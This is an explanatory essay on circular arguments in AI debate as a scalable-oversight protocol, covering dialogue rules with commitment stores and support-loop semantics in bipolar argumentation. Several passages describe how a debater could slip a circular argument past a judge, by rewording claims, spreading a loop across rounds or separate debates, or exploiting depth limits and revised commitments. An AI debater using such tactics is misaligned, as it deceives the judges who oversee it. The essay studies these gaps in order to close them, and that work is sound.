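# Circular and question-begging arguments in AI debate

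## Circular arguments and AI debate: the basic ideas

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge rewards the one that argued better. Proponents hope that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can recognise it after an able opponent has attacked the wrong one. In a circular argument, a claim supports itself, directly or through other claims. Such arguments raise the question of whether the judge will notice when a debater's claims support only one another, and whether the rules will make that debater lose.

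Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a scientific report. People who do not understand the science cannot tell the system what to correct. Debate is one of the main proposed solutions, and researchers still disagree about how well it works.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters, decided by a judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the full transcript and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning. A debate protocol is a particular set of such rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026)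 describes the rules as constraining the debaters and telling the judge how to evaluate their arguments.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bob's plan fails because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply may change the judge's mind, and the debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change it again. A full justification of the answer would be a huge branching tree of every point and counterpoint. The debate follows a single path through that tree, and if both debaters are strong, the path is evidence about the whole tree.

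Recursion keeps the path short. A recursive debate settles a claim by splitting it into subclaims and examining one or more of them in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number, and how many there are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts for the halves must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice has to split it again. They continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge never counts the primes and does only simple arithmetic before that test. Protocols of this kind usually set a depth limit, the maximum number of times the debate may recurse before the judge must decide.

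All this depends on an assumption, which Irving and colleagues state openly, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question and first tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image and between them revealed six pixels to an image classifier, which served as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the lying one had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of games. Without that commitment, it won 74.4%.

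Results with arguments in ordinary language are more uneven. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single model argues its case and the judge questions it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges, while the effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most findings come from set-ups in which the debaters can read reference material that the judge can't. A gap in access to information is easier to bridge than a gap in reasoning ability. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a judge would catch a particular kind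 of bad argument.

Debate is meant as a training method in which the judge's verdicts become the reward. Over many debates, the model should learn to give answers it can defend. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and brought up the relevant criticisms. If nobody challenges a circular argument, it may therefore win, but the win would not be evidence for its answer.

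### Amplification and HCH

Debate grew out of an older proposal, amplification, and shares its tree-like shape. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result so that it can answer the harder question directly next time. Repeating this is supposed to build up answers that no single person could have produced. The ideal behind amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who may pass subquestions to further copies. Barnes again gave Filan the holiday example, in which one copy looks up flight prices, another the climate and a third the travel restrictions. An amplified system is meant to imitate the whole tree, whereas two debaters follow one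 branch.

### Circular, question-begging, well-founded

The rest of this text uses the example of a patch, a small change to a computer program, written by an AI system. The question is whether to install it. Alice argues that the patch is safe because it passed the test suite, a collection of automatic checks on the program, and that the suite is reliable because it passes safe patches such as this one. Nobody disputes that the patch passed, since the log records the result. But the result supports Alice's claim only if the suite is reliable, and she infers its reliability from the safety of the patch.

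An argument is circular if its premise restates its conclusion, even in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who imagined someone arguing that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone may express their sentiments without limit. A circle can also span more than one inference. In Descartes's illustration, people believe the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe in God because the Bible says that he exists.

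A question-begging argument has a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept, but it need not be circular. For example, two people might agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. One of them argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. The speaker assumes the point the other person doubts, but the premise does not restate the conclusion, and the speaker has not used the conclusion to support it. How far question-begging and circularity overlap is disputed. In the exchange in *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998), Wilson assumed that a question-begging premise must be equivalent to the conclusion, while a commentator replied that it is enough if accepting the premise somehow depends on accepting the conclusion. The capital-punishment example supports the commentator's view.

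Alice's argument would be better if its chain of reasons ended somewhere. A justification is well-founded when every chain of reasons in it ends, after finitely many steps, in something that one accepts without further reasons. *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes foundationalism as the view that all justified beliefs have well-founded justifications. Aikin (2018), *Epistemic infinitism*, describes coherentists as thinking that justifying reasons come in large packages whose members support one another. Infinitists reject both circles and foundations. According to *Infinitism in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that no reason may repeat the claim it supports and that no reason is sufficient without a further one. So a chain of reasons can fail to be well-founded without being circular,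 because it may never end.

A debate can avoid some of this disagreement because it has a judge and a final statement. The natural final statement is one the judge can check unaided, such as the single number at the end of the prime-counting game. That game is certain to reach one because each range is half the size of the one before. There is no such guarantee when Alice moves from the patch to the suite and back again, because nothing shrinks with each step.

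### Why a valid argument can be worthless to a doubter

Circular arguments are logical by the usual test, which is deductive validity. An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. "The patch is safe, therefore the patch is safe" is valid because its premise and conclusion are the same claim.

The trouble shows up once one asks what the loop rules out. Write P for "the patch is safe" and R for "the suite is reliable", take the log as given, and be generous to Alice by treating both of her steps as strict: if R then P, and if P then R. There are four combinations of true and false. Her steps exclude the two in which one claim is true and the other false. They leave the case where both are true, and they leave the case where both are false, which is exactly what a doubter suspects: a useless suite has waved through a dangerous patch. The doubter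 can grant every step and go on doubting. (In practice the step from P to R is much weaker than this, since a suite that passed everything would pass safe patches too.)

Mathematicians use the same circular structure legitimately. Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* points out that it is not fallacious to prove several propositions equivalent by a ring of implications. The ring proves that the propositions are either all true or all false, and nobody claims that it proves any of them.

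The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* describes cases where a person can acquire justification for the premise only by already having independent justification for the conclusion. The inference is then good, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no new reason to accept it. Some philosophers resist the harshest version of this verdict, often when discussing G. E. Moore's attempt to prove that there is a material world by pointing to his hands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* reports that those sympathetic to Moore sometimes reply that an argument may justify its conclusion and still be unable to resolve doubt. This defense makes little difference for AI debate, because the purpose of the debate is to resolve the judge's doubt.

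We may not be able to tell from the words of an argument whether it begs the question. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares two views. On the objective view, an argument begs the question if no one could justifiably believe the premise except on the basis of the conclusion. On the subjective view, it does so if the arguer's own belief in the premise depends on believing the conclusion. Ritola's bank loan example has the same structure as the patch example. A loan applicant offers Mrs Smith as a reference, the manager asks how she can know that Mrs Smith is trustworthy, and the applicant assures her of it. The manager could have checked on Mrs Smith in other ways, so the argument doesn't beg the question on the objective view. But the manager still makes a mistake if she trusts the applicant only on Mrs Smith's word and Mrs Smith only on the applicant's. Ritola concludes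 that we need both accounts.

The same applies to the patch. An engineer could check whether the suite rejects patches with known faults. If the judge has seen the suite pass such a test, Alice's case is sound without her circular argument. If the judge hasn't, her case depends entirely on it. A rule that penalised every circular argument in a transcript would treat these two situations alike, which seems wrong.

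Alice uses a source's own results to show that the source is reliable, which philosophers call epistemic circularity. Many current theories of knowledge let us learn things from a source before we know it is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, these theories therefore also let us establish a source's reliability the way Alice does, which seems too easy. But requiring us to know first that a source is reliable raises the ancient problem of how we could ever come to know that. A judge can ask for the test with the faulty patches without solving this problem.

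### Mutual attack is something else

Two arguments can refer to each other without being circular. Suppose a security scanner has flagged the patch. Alice says the warning is a false alarm because the patch passed the suite. Bob says the pass is worthless because the scanner found a flaw. Each argument is a reason to reject the other, as with Alaska and Bali, and at most one can be right. When claims support each other in a loop, they agree, and both may be right or both wrong.

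A mutual attack and a support loop look alike when drawn as arrows, which is one reason formal theories use separate kinds of arrow for attack and support. A judge faced with a mutual attack is visibly stuck and looks for further evidence. A judge gets no such signal from a support loop, because every claim they ask about comes with a reason. Support loops are also awkward for Bob. Irving and colleagues want it to be enough for a debater to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, but in a loop each step may be reasonable on its own, and the flaw is in how the steps depend on one another.

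### Where a loop can sit

A circular argument is easiest to catch when Alice makes all of it in one speech, because the judge can look at both halves together. Even then, the kind of rewording Whately described may hide the circle.

A loop can also stretch across several rounds of a debate. In round two, Alice argues that the patch is safe because it passed the test suite. Several rounds later, after a long exchange about what the suite covers, she argues that the suite is reliable because the patches it has passed, including this one, are safe. The transcript contains both halves of the loop, but they are far apart. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Such a judge may find each step acceptable and never consider the two halves together. A depth limit can make this worse by ending the debate when Alice is halfway round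 the loop and has just given a reason for her latest claim.

Last, a circle can span separate questions that no single judge sees together. One debate asks whether the patch is safe, and its judge accepts as an earlier finding that the suite is reliable. Another debate asks whether the suite is reliable, and a different judge accepts as an earlier finding that the patch is safe. Neither transcript contains a circle, so even a perfect reader of either would find nothing to object to. The same can happen in a tree of people answering subquestions. Barnes remarked to Filan that imitating such a tree with 30 nodes would take 30 different people, because people at different nodes are not supposed to have the whole context. One person might receive the question about the patch and another, further down, the question about the suite, without either knowing that the other question exists.

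## Dialogue rules that forbid circular arguments

When a circular argument occurs entirely within one dialogue, someone can record what each speaker has said and forbid the move that completes the circle. Walton (2006), *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, traces this idea to Aristotle, who treated begging the question in two ways. In the first, two people argue under rules, and the one who has to prove a thesis to the other "begs for" the point at issue instead. In the second, someone tries to prove a claim from premises that are no better known than the claim itself. Debating under strict rules then fell out of use for some two thousand years, which is partly why the phrase "begging the question" now puzzles people. The logician Charles Hamblin returned to the idea in his book *Fallacies* (1970), using formal games of dialogue to study bad arguments.

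### Commitment stores

In Hamblin's games, each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the statements the speaker has accepted. Woods and Walton (1978) use one of these games, which they call H, in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*. A speaker in H can make a statement, ask a question, ask "Why S?" of a statement S, withdraw a commitment, or demand that the other speaker resolve a contradiction. A statement goes into the speaker's store, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer denies it, declines to accept it or asks why. A speaker usually answers "Why S?" with another statement T and "if T then S".

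A speaker's commitments are the claims they have gone on record as accepting, which may differ from what they believe. Walton points out that we can find commitments by reading the text of the dialogue, whereas beliefs are private. Hamblin did not require a speaker's commitment store to be consistent, because speakers would then have to detect very remote consequences of what they had said. So a speaker in H can accept one claim, accept that it implies a second, and still not accept the second.

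### Blocking the question

Hamblin guards against circular arguments with two rules. A speaker may ask "Why S?" only if the hearer accepts S and the speaker does not, since otherwise the question is pointless. The answer may use only statements that both speakers already accept.

Suppose Alice and Bob argue about the patch under these rules. As before, P is "the patch is safe", R is "the suite is reliable", and both accept the log. Bob asks "Why P?" and Alice answers with R and "if R then P". Her answer is legal only if Bob already accepts R. If he does, he may not ask "Why R?", because only someone who does not accept R may ask that. If he doesn't, Alice has broken the second rule and must first get him to accept R some other way. Either way, the dialogue never reaches the point where she would cite P in support of R.

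This works, but it has serious drawbacks. When Bob accepts R, the rules forbid his question, so Alice never has to give the circular answer that would have exposed her. She also may not answer a challenge with a premise that is new to Bob, though most arguments are worth hearing because they offer new premises. Walton mentions a weaker form of the second rule, which also allows premises that the other speaker can come to accept later in the dialogue. Under that form, something else has to stop Alice from returning to P.

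### Blocking the answer

The system DC in Mackenzie's *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979) blocks Alice's answer instead. When Bob asks "Why P?", the system removes P from his commitment store and adds the challenge. Alice then may not use P to answer any of his challenges, because P is under challenge.

Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, tested an amended version of DC by having two computer programs debate capital punishment. The programs picked their moves at random, and a software referee enforced the rules. In four debates the programs made 258 legal moves, of which the researchers judged 19 to be fallacious. The referee intervened 35 times, and the researchers thought it was wrong in 24 of those cases. These totals include other faults, such as misrepresenting an opponent, so they don't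 measure how well DC detects circular arguments, but some of the mistaken interventions did involve circularity. In one debate, a program challenged the statement that innocent people get killed, received a reason and raised no objection to it. A few turns later the referee still barred the other program from using the statement, because the challenge had never lapsed.

Mackenzie later relaxed the rule. A statement could now answer a challenge if the challenger had not challenged that statement, or if it followed from the challenger's commitments by modus ponens (the step from "R" and "if R then P" to "P"). That deals with the case above. But Yuan and colleagues found a debate in which one program defended a claim by citing its own thesis, that capital punishment is unacceptable. The relaxed rule would allow this because the opponent had never formally asked "why" about the thesis, even though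 the whole debate was about it.

Their own system, DE, has a different test. A statement may answer a challenge if the challenger currently accepts it, if it follows by modus ponens from what the challenger accepts, or if it has never been in the challenger's store. They illustrate the test with a circle of five moves, which has the same form as the patch dialogue.

Alice opens by stating P, which goes into both stores. Bob asks "Why P?", and P leaves his store. Alice answers R. R has never been in Bob's store, so the answer is legal, and R and "if R then P" go into both stores. Bob then asks "Why R?", and R leaves his store, leaving only "if R then P". On the fifth move, Alice offers P as the reason for R. Bob does not currently accept P, P does not follow from "if R then P" alone, and P is not new to him because it was in his store after Alice's opening statement. The move fails every part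 of the test, so it is illegal. Alice must withdraw R or find another reason for it, for example that the suite has rejected patches with known faults.

In three debates under DE, the programs gave 11 legal answers to challenges, and Yuan and colleagues found no question-begging among them. The referee banned three other answers as question-begging, all correctly in their view. These results are encouraging, but 11 answers is a very small sample, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. The programs also chose at random, so the debates did not test whether programs designed to get around the rules could do so.

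A ban on circular arguments does not make Alice's case well-founded, because she can keep supporting each statement with a new one. She could support R by saying that the suite's author is careful, support that by saying that the author's employer hires only careful people, and continue for as long as Bob keeps asking. Walton discusses the same tactic with references, where a debater cites each source to support the one before. He proposes a rule that nobody may appeal to the same source twice in such a chain, and adds that the rules must also exclude an infinite regress.

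### A circle that breaks no rule

The hardest case for these systems comes from Woods and Walton, and it arises because participants have the right to change their minds. Suppose Bob initially accepts R and accepts that P and R imply each other. He asks "Why P?", Alice cites R, and he accepts P. They talk about something else for a while. Then Bob "gets the jitters", withdraws his commitment to R and asks "Why R?" Alice cites P, which he still accepts, and he accepts R again.

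Alice has supported P with R and R with P, yet every move here obeys both of Hamblin's rules. DE also allows this circle, because P is in Bob's store by the time Alice cites it.

Woods and Walton compare this with what they call cumulative systems, in which a claim, once established, stays established. Circles are easy to exclude there, because we can list the claims in the order they were established and allow each one to be argued for only from earlier ones. The numbered theorems of a textbook work in much the same way. By that standard Alice's second argument is circular, because nobody had established P before R. But H is not cumulative, and a defender of Alice can say that Bob merely vacillated, as he was entitled to do.

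One possible repair is to record what each accepted claim rests on. Woods and Walton consider saying that P rests on R if Bob accepted P immediately after Alice offered R as a reason. In a circular argument, P and R would then rest on each other, and the record would show the circle. They find this definition inadequate because Bob may have had other reasons for P all along or found some in the meantime.

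Walton later concluded that the dialogue is circular but not fallacious. When Bob withdraws R, he cancels Alice's first argument. He still accepts P but doubts R, so Alice can properly use P as a premise to persuade him of R. Walton takes this to prove that some circular arguments do not beg the question.

This seems too hasty. If R was Bob's only reason for P, he should have dropped P when he dropped R, and Alice is taking advantage of his oversight. If he had another reason for P, her second argument is a good one, but its support comes from that other reason and not from the circle. These cases can look the same in a commitment store, which lists what Bob accepts but not why.

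### Structure, use or reasons

People who disagree about Alice's second argument usually disagree about what kind of fault begging the question is.

The structural view locates circularity in the form of the argument. In its simplest version, the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan held that in every genuine case the conclusion is identical to a premise or to part of one. Woods and Walton object that this is not so for many circular arguments that have the form of a disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not B; therefore A"). Suppose Alice says that either the patch is safe or the moon is made of cheese, and that the moon is not made of cheese. Her conclusion is not one of her premises, but nobody would grant her the first premise without already thinking the patch safe. *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question* (McKeon, 2015) gives a more careful structural test. We collect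 all the premises, direct and indirect, that a particular reasoner would have to accept in order to accept the conclusion, and check whether the conclusion is among them. This test detects Alice's loop through the suite, but it depends on the particular reasoner as well as the argument's form.

A purely structural view also has to explain what is wrong with a deductively valid form. In 1971, the philosopher Richard Robinson denied that begging the question is a fallacy. Roy Sorensen replied with an argument whose only premise, that there is a fallacy of begging the question, is also its conclusion. Robinson would concede that the fallacy exists whether he called this argument good or condemned it as question-begging. Caravello explains in *Breaking Out of the Circle* (2018) that Robinson's only way out is to reject the premise, and argues that this doesn't help him.

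Walton holds the pragmatic view that begging the question is a fault in how someone uses an argument against a particular doubter. He says an argument has a probative function, which means it is supposed to remove a doubt about the conclusion using premises that the doubter accepts, or can come to accept, independently. A question-begging argument can't do this, even if it is valid. *Statements of inference and begging the question* (McKeon, 2017) gives a different pragmatic account. On this account, people who present an argument as a statement of inference beg the question if neither they nor their audience could perform that inference, given what they explicitly believe.

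The epistemic view is about reasons for belief. In Woods and Walton's version, an argument is circular for a person who would have to know the conclusion to know one of the premises. Other versions, such as the subjective account Ritola applied to the bank loan, concern the speaker's own reasons.

The two views can lead to different verdicts. Suppose Bob accepts R only because Alice told him it was true, and Alice believes R only because she believes P. When she argues from R to P, Bob accepts her premise and doesn't object, so a rule that checks commitments will allow the argument. But if we judge the argument by Alice's reasons for believing R, it begs the question. Now suppose Bob has watched the suite reject faulty patches but stubbornly refuses to accept R. Alice's argument will not persuade him, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

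Walton thinks that the dialogue and epistemic approaches should be used together, and that it is easier to start with commitments because the evidence for them is in the text. This is a good reason for anyone writing enforceable rules, since a referee can look up whether Bob accepted R but not why Alice believes it.

### The case for harmless circles

Some circular reasoning is meant to explain something rather than prove it. Walton imagines an economist who says that a state is in recession because people are leaving, that they are leaving because taxes are high, and that taxes are high because the recession has put people out of work. This may be correct as an explanation, since the causes do feed back into one another, but it would not help someone who doubted that there was a recession. Someone who asks "why" can be asking for an explanation or for a proof, so a rule that treats every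 "why" the same way will sometimes forbid a true account of a feedback loop.

A stronger defence concerns arguments that do aim to persuade. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2002) counts a question-begging argument as reasonable if the listener has reasons, independent of the conclusion, to accept the premises, fails to reason from them, and rejects or accepts the conclusion on bad grounds. Suppose that Bob saw the suite reject faulty patches last month but has stopped thinking about it, and now rejects this patch because he distrusts anything written on a Friday. Alice's circular speech might remind him of that evidence and so leave him with a better-supported belief than he started with.

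However, Alice could mention last month's test instead. If she knows about it, a rule against circular arguments only requires her to say a sentence about it, which will also help a listener who never saw the test. If she doesn't know about it, her argument helped Bob by luck. So the criterion may well show that some circular arguments help a listener, but it gives us little reason to let debaters rely on them.

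### Memory, and knowing when two sentences say the same thing

All these rules require a record of earlier moves. When Alice returns to P at the end of the five-move exchange under DE, P is no longer in Bob's store, so the referee needs the store's history to see that P is not a new claim. To deal with Bob's jitters, the referee would also need to know which of his acceptances depend on which, so that P could be removed along with R.

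The rules also require a way to tell when two sentences state the same claim. The programs in Yuan and colleagues' experiment drew on a prepared stock of propositions, so a repeated claim was always the same item. People, however, can reword a claim. If Alice closes her circle with the words "installing this change will do no harm", a referee who compares wordings will count this as a new statement, and under DE a new statement is automatically acceptable. Argument-diagramming software does not solve the problem. When Walton put Whately's argument about free speech into a program called Araucaria, it produced two boxes joined by an arrow, as it would for any other argument with one premise, and a human reader had to notice that both boxes contained the same claim.

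To decide whether two statements make the same claim, the referee needs a test narrower than logical equivalence but broader than identical wording. Given the axioms of arithmetic, any two theorems of arithmetic are equivalent, so a rule that treated equivalent statements as one claim would forbid mathematicians from proving one theorem from another. A rule that compared only wording would miss a rephrasing like Alice's. The referee therefore has to understand what the statements mean.

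## Support loops in formal argumentation

Suppose the referee can tell when two sentences state the same claim, so that each claim in a debate appears only once. We can then draw the debate as a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow wherever one argument bears on another. A circular argument becomes a closed path of arrows. A computer can find such a path easily, but the logicians who study these graphs still disagree about what a judge should conclude from it.

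### From attacks to supports

Most of this work builds on a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, whose argumentation frameworks contain only arguments and attacks. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another, and it defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. It represents a position someone could reasonably hold.

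The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. We can compute it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, deleting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating until nothing changes. A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains, and a stable extension also attacks every argument outside itself. When Alice's test result and Bob's scanner warning attack each other, the grounded extension is empty and each argument alone forms a preferred extension, which corresponds to the judge who is visibly stuck.

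In such a framework, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, showed people dialogues in five stages and asked how the statements were related. The participants saw positive relations that this kind of defence did not fully account for, although Polberg and Hunter describe their results as indicative only. Similarly, in Alice's loop, the reliability of the suite helps her claim about the patch without attacking anything.

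A bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports. Each attack or support is an ordered pair of arguments, drawn as an arrow from the first to the second. A support cycle, or support loop, is a path of supports that leads from an argument back to itself.

People may disagree about which supports to draw. *Collective Argumentation* (Chen, 2021) studies what happens when a group combines its members' graphs, for example by keeping each support that a majority accepts. This can create a loop that nobody drew. Suppose one person accepts the supports from A to B and B to C, another accepts B to C and C to A, and a third accepts C to A and A to B. None of their graphs contains a loop, but each support has two votes out of three, so the combined graph runs from A to B to C and back to A.

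### Three readings of a support arrow

Logicians read the arrow from R ("the suite is reliable") to P ("the patch is safe") in three main ways. On the necessary reading, we may accept P only if we also accept R. On the deductive reading, if we accept R we must also accept P. On the evidential reading, some arguments, called prima facie arguments, need no support, and we may accept any other argument only if a chain of supports connects it to one of them.

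The readings also differ in how attacks spread. On the necessary reading, P needs R, so an attack on R also counts against P. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) describes the opposite direction for the deductive reading, where accepting R means accepting P, so an attack on P also counts against R. Reversing every support arrow turns necessary support into deductive support, and vice versa.

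Reversing the arrows in a loop still leaves a loop, so on both readings Alice's two supports mean that we must accept both P and R or neither. These are the same two possibilities that her circular argument left open earlier, and neither reading determines which to choose. On the evidential reading, we accept neither, because P and R are not prima facie arguments and nothing outside the loop supports them.

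### Why early theories left cycles out

Polberg (2014) explains in *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* that, in the original bipolar frameworks of Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex, one could accept an argument without its supporters, and supports served mainly to derive additional attacks. A support loop therefore caused no special difficulty for most purposes. According to Chen, the original papers concentrated on acyclic frameworks because these have convenient properties, such as a single stable extension that is also the only preferred one. Frameworks with cycles can have more than one.

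Cycles became a serious problem once acceptance depended on support. *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes a long debate about whether to allow support cycles. One side argued that support is transitive, so it should not return to its starting point. The other replied that a framework may combine several people's arguments, and cycles may then occur even if nobody wants them.

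Support loops also posed a technical obstacle. In the usual definition for necessary support, an argument is acceptable if all its attackers are defeated and all its supporters are acceptable. Without cycles, we can work back along the supports until we reach arguments that have no supporters. In Alice's loop, though, P is acceptable if R is, and R is acceptable if P is. The definition is satisfied if both are acceptable and also if neither is, so it doesn't determine whether P and R are acceptable.

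### Counting every argument on a loop as defeated

Alfano and colleagues settle it by adding one condition to the old definition. Their Definition 7 describes two sets of arguments for any set S that we might accept:

- DEF(S), the defeated arguments, contains an argument a if a member of S attacks a, or if a member of DEF(S) supports a, or if a path of supports leads from a back to a.
- ACC(S), the acceptable arguments, contains a if every attacker of a is in DEF(S) and every supporter of a is in ACC(S).

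S is a complete extension if it equals ACC(S) and shares no member with DEF(S). The new condition, about a path from a back to a, does not depend on S, so an argument on a loop is defeated whatever else we accept. The condition about defeated supporters then also defeats everything that depends on the loop. For frameworks without loops, the definition gives the same results as before.

Example 5 in their paper has six arguments. Arguments a and b support each other, and b supports c. Then c attacks d, d attacks e, and e supports f. We can turn this into a story about the patch:

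- a: The patch is safe.
- b: The suite is reliable.
- c: The scanner's warning is a false alarm.
- d: The scanner has found a flaw.
- e: We can install the patch tonight.
- f: Users will have the patch by morning.

Arguments a and b are on a support loop, so they are defeated. Argument c depends on b, so it is defeated too. Since c was the only attacker of d, we can accept d. Then d defeats e, and f is defeated as a result. The only complete extension is {d}, which is also grounded, preferred and stable.

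If we had accepted the loop, every verdict would have been reversed. We would accept a, b and c, reject the warning, and accept e and f. So the decision about the loop determines whether we accept arguments two attacks away from it. Under Definition 7, a loop cannot strengthen an attack, so Bob does not have to rebut the claim that his warning is a false alarm. This matters in a debate with a limited number of statements, because otherwise Alice could make him use up some of his statements answering a circular argument.

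Polberg separates the question of whether a debater may rely on a circular argument from the question of whether a debater must defend against an opponent's. Definition 7 combines the two. She develops one family of semantics that allows cycles on both sides and another that allows them on neither, and she thinks mixed rules could also suit some situations. An example of a mixed rule would be a debate protocol that stopped Alice from winning with a loop but still required Bob to answer it.

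### Logic programs and "a if a"

Definition 7 has an older counterpart in logic programming, where a program is a list of rules for deriving facts. To translate a bipolar framework with necessary supports, we write one rule for each argument: accept it if we reject all its attackers and accept all its supporters. Example 5 becomes the following program:

- a if b
- b if a
- c if b
- d if not c
- e if not d
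- f if e

To test a proposed solution, we use it to fill in the "not" conditions, then derive whatever the remaining rules allow, starting from nothing. The solution is a stable model if we derive exactly what we proposed. Suppose we propose that only d is true. Then "not c" holds, so we derive d. "Not d" fails, so we cannot derive e or f. We never derive a, b or c because each must be derived from another of the three. We end up with d alone, so the proposed solution is a stable model.

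Now suppose we propose a, b, c, e and f. "Not d" holds, which gives us e and then f, while "not c" fails and removes the rule for d. But we still can't derive a, b or c, since proposing them doesn't derive them. We get only e and f, so the set we proposed is not a stable model.

The simplest case is an argument that supports only itself, which becomes the rule "a if a". Starting from nothing, we never derive a, so a is false. Alfano and colleagues say that this principle against self-support inspired their semantics. They also prove that the complete extensions of any bipolar framework correspond exactly to the partial stable models of its program. (Partial stable models are a version of stable models that may leave some arguments undecided.)

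Allowing support loops leaves the computation in the same complexity classes as in Dung's frameworks, which have only attacks. Checking whether a given set is the grounded extension, or whether it is complete or stable, takes polynomial time. Checking whether a set is preferred is coNP-complete. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one stable or preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from choosing between sides that attack each other, and support loops add no such choices because Definition 7 always rules them out.

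### Tracing support back to evidence

The evidential systems of Nir Oren and Timothy Norman give a similar result by a different method. They include a special argument that represents the evidence and needs no support. As Polberg presents the definition, an argument *a* has evidential support from a set *S* if *a* is that special argument, or if some arguments in *S* together support *a* and each of them has evidential support from *S* with *a* removed.

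Removing *a* excludes circular arguments. To show that P has evidential support, Alice has to show that R has it, without using P. If P is her only support for R, she fails. The same standard applies to attacks, since only an attack with evidential support needs an answer.

Abstract dialectical frameworks are more general. They replace separate attack and support relations with an acceptance condition for each argument, a logical formula about other arguments. For example, the condition for a might be "b and not c". If instead the condition for a is b and the condition for b is a, accepting both arguments satisfies both conditions. But Alfano and colleagues point out that {a, b} is not a stable model, because each member of a stable model must have a non-circular justification.

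Polberg gives an example in which checking the conditions one at a time would mislead us. We may accept a if we reject c or accept b, b if we accept a, and c if we accept c. The set {a, b} is stable even though a and b can support each other. We reject c because it rests only on itself, which gives us a reason to accept a, and a then gives us a reason to accept b. If we add c, every condition is still satisfied, but a and b are now supported only by each other, because the only non-circular reason for a required us to reject c.

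### Fish and white wine

Alfano and colleagues also apply their principle to a restaurant menu, with a strange result. The arguments are the dishes and drinks that may appear on it. Fish and meat exclude each other unless a sorbet comes between them, red and white wine exclude each other, and white wine requires fish. Example 7 adds that fish requires white wine, which creates a support loop. The preferred menus are then meat with red wine, with or without sorbet, and no menu with fish qualifies.

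Most diners would accept fish with white wine. The two requirements mean only that the menu must contain both or neither. The restaurant doesn't need evidence for fish before serving it, so it can meet both requirements by serving both. The necessary reading was supposed to mean only that we may not accept one argument without another, but Definition 7 rejects a combination that meets this condition.

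Tang (2025), in *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems*, objects to rules of this kind because an argument on a support cycle may well be justified. Tang's semantics allows us to accept such an argument. In one version, each argument is labelled accepted, rejected or undecided based only on its immediate neighbours, and an argument that supports only itself may have any of the three labels. For a stricter version based on extensions, Tang's example lists only acceptance, but his definition also allows the argument to be undecided.

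This suits the menu example better, but it works badly for the patch example. The six arguments of Example 5 have two complete extensions in Tang's sense. In one, we accept the loop, the false-alarm claim, and the plan to install the patch tonight. In the other, all six arguments are undecided. We can't accept the scanner's warning in either extension, even though its only attacker is a claim that depends on Alice's loop. Nobody can remove the loop, because nothing attacks it. In a debate, Alice could neutralise any objection by attacking it with a claim that rests on a loop.

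I think the two cases differ because a menu is a choice and the safety of a patch is a matter of fact.

Definition 7 is the better rule for AI debate because a judge needs a reason to believe that the patch is safe, and the debaters are supposed to supply it. A restaurant, by contrast, may adopt any combination that meets its requirements.

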